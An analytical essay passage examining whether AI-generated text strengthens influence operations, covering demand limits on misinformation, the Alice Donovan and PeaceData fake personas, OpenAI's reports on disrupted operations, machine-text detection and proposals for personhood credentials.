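Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that a greater supply of falsehoods will have little effect because demand limits consumption. Extra supply could spread further only if demand were unmet or supply were limited, and they see no evidence for either. Misinformation was already cheap and abundant, yet the average internet user consumed very little. Most of the consumption came from a small, very active group of people, who tend to distrust institutions or to be strong partisans. Attention is also finite, so new falsehoods largely compete with old ones. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies.

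In CITAP's *Alice Marwick on ChatGPT and disinformation*, the researcher Alice Marwick says that focusing on the technology distracts from why a false claim would be "resonant" with its audience. On this view, a propagandist's main problem is finding a story that people are ready to believe, and producing more stories does not solve it.

Real campaigns have struggled for attention. According to CyberScoop, Meta said that real users did little to amplify the fake news outlets of Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that experimented with AI. Another pro-Russian campaign, Operation Overload, had plenty of content but apparently too few people looking at it. It emailed its own fakes to hundreds of media and fact-checking organisations and asked them to investigate, according to RSN's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*.

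*The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) measures the response to misinformation on X. Its engagement index adds standardised scores for reposts and replies and subtracts twice the score for likes, so a low value means people mostly liked a post without discussing or sharing it. AI-generated posts scored lower than genuine material with a false caption. The index describes the type of attention a post received, not the amount, so a low-scoring post may still have had a very large audience. The study also covers images and other media, where the economics may differ from those of text.

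The difficulty of maintaining fake accounts may limit propaganda more than the cost of text does. Cooper Raterink argued in Tech Policy Press in 2021 that maintaining such accounts was expensive and risky. Since well-known political figures had spread most of the misleading content around the 2020 US election, he thought a propagandist's money might be better spent "on talking heads than on talking bots". Musser agrees that maintaining accounts often costs more than producing their content.

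Buying an account, at least, has become cheap. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduces an index of daily prices for fake account verifications. Min (2025) reports in *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a ‘thriving underground market’, study finds* that some cost as little as 8 cents. At that price, the 2,290 verifications the South Korean ring would have needed would cost about $183. But 8 cents is the lowest price and pays only for the verification. The operator still has to keep the platform from closing the account and get other users interested in it.

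### Can the essay's reply be tested?

DiResta's reply to the argument from demand depends on defining success broadly. She counts propaganda as successful if it changes minds through opinion pieces, uses comments to suggest a majority that doesn't exist, or makes people more cynical in general.

The argument from demand applies best to opinion pieces, which readers have to choose to open. It applies less well to comments, which can appear where an audience already exists. The South Korean ring, for example, targeted the comments under 675 news articles that already had readers. Volume also matters more there, because faking a majority takes many comments with different wording. Cheap, distinct text is most useful for this purpose, provided the operator has enough accounts.

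The survey experiment with GPT-3's propaganda tested whether articles change the minds of people who are given them to read. Researchers could test the false majority in a similar way, by varying the share of generated comments under a news article and asking readers what they think most people believe. To measure a real campaign, they would also need the platform's records of who saw the comments. The simulated campaigns in *IO Factory* cannot substitute for this measurement, since their results "do not estimate real-world persuasion".

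Cynicism is much harder to test. Daepp and colleagues (2025) interviewed fact-checkers, journalists and officials in Taiwan and India, as well as influencers and political consultants in India, and concluded that deception was neither the main reason for using AI in propaganda nor its main effect. Their conclusion supports DiResta's decision to look beyond whether people believe a fake, but interviews cannot establish that generated text made the public more cynical. Researchers would have to measure trust before and after a surge of such text, and compare people who encountered it with similar people who did not. They would also need to decide in advance what result would count against the claim, since the essay does not specify one.

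## Can fake authors still be traced, and should speakers prove they are real?

Large amounts of easily produced text would do less harm if investigators could still catch the people who post it. DiResta expects them to lose that ability and calls future propaganda "untraceable". But detecting machine-written text, discovering fake authors and tracing them to an operator depend on different evidence, so one can become harder while another does not.

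### Alice Donovan and PeaceData

DiResta opens her essay with "Alice Donovan", a persona that she says "a bit of detective work" could expose. According to CounterPunch's *Go Ask Alice* (2017), the detective work began only after a Washington Post reporter phoned the site's editors on 30 November 2017 (the essay misdates this to 2018). He had seen a leaked FBI document that described Donovan as a fictitious identity with some relationship to Russia. The editors had published five of her articles over 18 months without suspecting anything.

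The editors then searched the web for sentences from Donovan's work. One article was identical to a piece by "Sophie Mangal" of the Inside Syria Media Center, and others included passages from The Guardian and The National Interest. The editors asked Donovan for a phone call or a photo of a utility bill, and never heard from her again.

Mangal also turned out to be fake. St. Clair and Frank (2018) report in *Ghosts in the Propaganda Machine* that they tried four times to arrange a video call with her. The University of North Carolina, where she claimed to have studied, could not confirm that she had attended. Her name disappeared from the center's articles after the editors asked questions. Her colleague "Anna Jaunger" had published more than 500 stories in 14 months, using a photo from a London company's staff directory.

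All this was good evidence that the authors were fake, but it did not establish who had invented them. The editors wrote that they "still don't know" whether Donovan was a Russian troll. Organisations with access to other records made the attributions. DFRLab's *#TrollTracker* (2018) shows that a US indictment of Russian military intelligence officers listed Donovan as a fictitious character. The indictment also linked two of the officers' Twitter accounts to the same computer. One account belonged to DCLeaks, an outlet for stolen emails. According to the network analysis firm Graphika, the officers had used the Donovan persona to create DCLeaks's Facebook page. Facebook attributed the Inside Syria Media Center's page to Russian military intelligence too.

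The center's page had almost no audience. Stanford Internet Observatory's *New White Paper on GRU Online Operations Puts Spotlight on Pseudo-Think Tanks* reports that the page's 5,367 posts averaged 0.1 likes each. But 142 web domains reposted the center's articles, so the operation depended on editors who accepted work from strangers.

PeaceData, the Internet Research Agency's site from 2020, avoided some of these mistakes. In *IRA Again*, Nimmo, François and colleagues (2020) concluded that software had generated the portraits of all six of the site's invented staff. They pointed to mismatched spectacle frames and to eyes that lined up exactly when they overlaid the pictures. The site also hired freelancers, many of them new to journalism. Some told the Carnegie Endowment (2020) that they needed the income or a portfolio. One had written about Chinese political influence in New Zealand.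 The Business Standard's *Duped by Russia, freelancers ensnared in disinformation campaign* includes an email in which the site's fictitious manager thanked her and deplored meddling by "totalitarian countries like China (or Russia)".

Hiring real writers gave the operation fluent English but created what Nimmo and colleagues call "a pool of witnesses". The operation was still small when Facebook removed it, with only 198 likes on its English page.

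The table lists the clues from both operations and what generated content does to them.

| Clue | Effect of generated content |
|---|---|
| Articles copied from other outlets | Removes it |
| Awkward English and changes of style | Largely removes it |
| Stolen profile photos | Removes it, though generated faces may have flaws of their own |
| Hired journalists who can talk | Removes it if a model replaces them |
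| Refusal to speak by phone or video | Weakens it, since software can now imitate voices and faces |
| No record at the claimed university | Leaves it |
| Bylines that disappear after questions | Leaves it |
| Shared computers and accounts | Leaves it |

DiResta was therefore right about the clues she named, plagiarism and stolen photos. But the FBI supplied the first lead in both cases, and there is no public account of how it found either operation. So neither case shows that better prose would have kept the operation hidden.

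### Operations that used language models

In *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026), OpenAI described two operations that closely resemble these older ones. The first, a Russian operation that OpenAI named "Dark Clark", ran a supposed research organisation called the Social Research Center, apparently through a persona named Mia Clark. The center recruited people in Latin America who seem not to have known whom they were working for. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, much of what the center published was probably these recruits' own research and not AI-generated text. A Russian operation was thus still recruiting people this way six years after PeaceData, even though far better language models were available.

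The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. Huo (2026) explains in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that those reports helped expose campaigns not previously linked to Russia. Using a language model made attribution easier here, because the operators had described their work to a company that could read it.

OpenAI placed the operation in Category 5 of a six-level scale of reach, the highest level it had recorded for an operation it disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators also said that news outlets had picked up their false stories, but they were reporting to a superior and so had a reason to exaggerate their success.

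The second operation, "Bogus Bylines", came from Iran and is the closest modern match for Alice Donovan. Its operators placed almost 100 articles under the names of invented journalists, compared with the 28 different stories CounterPunch's editors had found under Donovan's name. The comparison is rough because the Iranian operators used several personas, but the operation shows that a fictitious freelancer could still get published in 2026.

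Other operators made the same mistake as the Russians. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a user with links to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on covert campaigns. ChatGPT refused the same user's request for help discrediting Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI then searched public sources and found online activity consistent with some of the tactics the user had described, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another set of accounts that used ChatGPT to polish work reports that revealed how the operators tried to avoid exposure.

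In August 2026, OpenAI banned a group of Russian accounts for promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" supposedly based in Israel. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that researchers whom the institute had listed as affiliates said they had no such connection. When an operator borrows a real expert's reputation, that expert can deny the connection, however well a model writes the institute's posts.

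These cases are a biased sample. OpenAI can report only on operators who used its models and whom it caught, and those who run an open model on their own computers leave OpenAI no records. Anthropic, Google and Meta publish similar reports with the same limitation. A company may see only part of a caught operator's work, because many operators use several companies' models, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) points out. The published cases show that some operations that use language models can still be traced, but they can't show what share of operations investigators find.

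Investigators can also discover an operation without being able to establish who ran it. In one 2026 investigation, OpenAI found an account that had posted the same images as an earlier Chinese operation, but judged this insufficient to prove a connection. Secondary Infektion, which investigators exposed in 2019, is a clearer example because it predates GPT-3 and so shows that careful operators could stay anonymous without a language model. Several teams studied it, yet *Lessons Learned and Questions Unanswered* reports no confirmed attribution to a specific group.

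### Detecting machine text

Machine text sometimes contains obvious signs of its origin. DC Weekly, the Russian propaganda site that used GPT-3 to rewrite news, published articles with the model's notes still in them. Otherwise, platforms have to look for statistical patterns. One method measures how predictable each word is, since older models used likely words more consistently than people do. Goldstein and colleagues judged in 2023 that such tools were too unreliable to justify action against an account, did not work on texts as short as a typical social media post, and would probably get worse as models improved.

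Detectors have since improved on longer passages, but short posts still give them little to measure. Even an accurate detector can produce many false positives when its target is rare. Suppose 10,000 out of a million posts are machine-written propaganda, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 9,000 propaganda posts and 9,900 others, so more than half of the flagged posts would be false positives.

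An AI company that stores its model's outputs can compare them with suspicious posts. A match can link a post to a customer's account, which a statistical detector cannot do. This works only if the platform and the AI company cooperate, and even small edits make a match less certain.

Machine authorship is also weak evidence of deception, since companies use chatbots for customer service and comedians use them for parody. Conversely, *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes an army of AI-run accounts that only repost what real people have written, which even a perfect text detector would not flag. DiResta's expectation that platforms would stop judging authenticity post by post is therefore reasonable, even if detectors keep improving.

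### Does suspicion help liars?

The "liar's dividend" is the advantage a person gains by dismissing real evidence as fake, as some of Donald Trump's supporters did with the *Access Hollywood* tape. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno measured it in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), using five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants saw reports of real political scandals and then hypothetical responses from the politicians. Calling the story false won back more support than silence or an apology.

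False claims of fakery worked against written reports but had little effect against video, the medium of DiResta's main example. That may change as people get used to realistic generated video. The false claims did not reduce participants' general trust in the media. The experiments thus support her concern that liars can exploit doubt, but not her broader forecast that trust will fall.

An experiment with Airbnb profiles by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, which Goldstein and colleagues cite, comes closer to that forecast. Participants trusted hosts equally whether they believed a person or a machine had written the profiles. But when they were told that the profiles were a mixture, they had less trust in the ones they suspected were machine-written. Social media readers are in a similar position, since they know that some accounts are automated but not which ones. However, the experiment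 concerned holiday rentals, and lower trust in suspicious profiles doesn't show that people would trust everyone less.

### Three ways to verify a speaker

DiResta suggests judging the speaker instead of the text, which can be done in several ways. Legal-name verification ties an account to an official identity. With a verified pseudonym, someone trustworthy checks who the writer is, but readers see only a pen name. Proof of personhood can show that a writer is a real person without revealing to anyone who they are.

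During the Iraq war, CounterPunch ran articles by "Werther", whom it described to readers as a defence budget analyst writing under a pen name. Its editors knew his background and readers knew the name was false, so the pseudonym deceived nobody. But the editors did not know who Donovan was.

The Donovan case also shows that an identity check protects only the service that carries it out, unless others learn of the result. Facebook had deactivated an account in her name after it failed an identity check, and The New York Times mentioned this in September 2017. CounterPunch's editors missed the article and published another Donovan piece in October.

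DiResta has two objections to requiring verified identities. One is that the requirement would give platforms more power. Twitter's blue check mark officially confirmed only who owned an account, but many users took it as an endorsement. When the company removed the mark from several far-right leaders in 2017, it was in effect deciding which speakers were respectable. The company, now X, has since sold check marks to subscribers, which makes them a poor guide to identity.

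She also objects that Americans have long valued anonymous speech. Hamilton, Madison and Jay published the *Federalist Papers* as "Publius", and Senator Mitt Romney used the name "Pierre Delecto" online. DiResta wants to keep such speech while reserving the public square "for people who exist". Proof of personhood fits that aim better than a legal-name rule does.

But propagandists are real people too, and could pass a check that asks them to prove it. Goldstein and colleagues note that operators can also hire cheap labour to pass a check, and that passing might make a fake account more credible. They still expect checks to disrupt accounts that post without supervision, such as one that a model fills with harmless posts while the operator logs in only to add political ones. Checks on social media would not affect fake news sites or the kind of emails to editors that got Donovan published.

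### How a personhood credential works

DiResta later helped to design a remedy of this kind as a primary author of *Personhood credentials*, written with researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft, universities and other organisations. The proposed credential would work as follows.

1. A person applies to an issuer, such as a government. The issuer checks that the applicant is real and has not already received a credential from it. This check relies on something offline, such as a visit in person or a passport.
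2. The applicant stores the credential on a phone or another device.
3. When a website asks for proof, the device sends a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical demonstration that it holds a valid credential, without revealing which one.
4. The website receives a pseudonym that is unique to that person and that site. If the person tries to register again, the site recognises the pseudonym.
5. If the person breaks the rules, the site can block the pseudonym and refuse further accounts.

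In a typical design, the device computes the pseudonym as *f(k, s)*, where *k* is a secret number on the device and *s* is the name of the site. The same *k* and *s* always produce the same pseudonym, which stops repeat registrations. Each site receives a pseudonym that appears unrelated to the others, so two companies cannot tell that they share a user, even if they compare records with the issuer.

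The credential therefore limits how many accounts a person can have, without revealing who the person is. Adler and colleagues want several competing issuers, so that no single institution controls access. If a site accepts *m* issuers and allows *n* accounts per credential, one person can open at most *m × n* accounts. With five issuers and three accounts per credential, the limit is 15. Under that limit, the South Korean comment ring, which used 2,290 IDs, would have needed at least 153 people.

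This partly answers the objection about hired labour. A worker can pass an ordinary check repeatedly for different accounts, but could lend a credential only a limited number of times on each site. Credentials would also expire or require regular renewal, which would make them harder to sell. They would help most where the number of people taking part matters, as in the US government's 2017 consultation on internet regulation, which received nearly 18 million fake comments.

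Credentials would do much less against the essay's main example. The Inside Syria Media Center had only six author personas, so six intelligence officers could have supplied all the credentials it needed. A credential also doesn't show that a person wrote the text, because its holder can hand the account to an AI agent. The paper even proposes using credentials to vouch for such agents. It also doesn't answer the claim that passing a check lends credibility, since it suggests that sites could label or promote verified accounts.

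### Objections and adoption

The paper includes concerns raised in discussions with civil liberties groups, security researchers and builders of identity systems. About 850 million people have no official identity document, so a credential based on one could exclude them. A hostile government could withhold credentials from dissidents. Readers might also dismiss anyone without a credential as a bot, which would give liars a new way to discredit genuine speech.

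Privacy depends on the issuer as well as the mathematics. A dishonest issuer could create credentials for people who do not exist, which would especially help a state that runs influence operations. A website could also trick users into uploading identity documents by pretending their credentials needed renewal. Adler and colleagues recommend audits and a choice of issuers, but a site would still have to decide which foreign governments' credentials to accept.

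Governments and companies have adopted parts of the idea. British Columbia offers a "Person Credential", which the paper cites as a relevant example. The company behind Worldcoin, now called World, verifies people by scanning their irises, and several governments have restricted its data collection. European Union law requires member states to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026. These wallets let people prove selected facts about themselves but do not, on their own, limit anyone to one account per site.

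China's national online identity service, which began in July 2025 and is officially voluntary, gives users a code to show to websites in place of their personal details. The code can hide a speaker's name from a website, but the government still knows whose code it is. A personhood credential is meant to hide the speaker's name from both.
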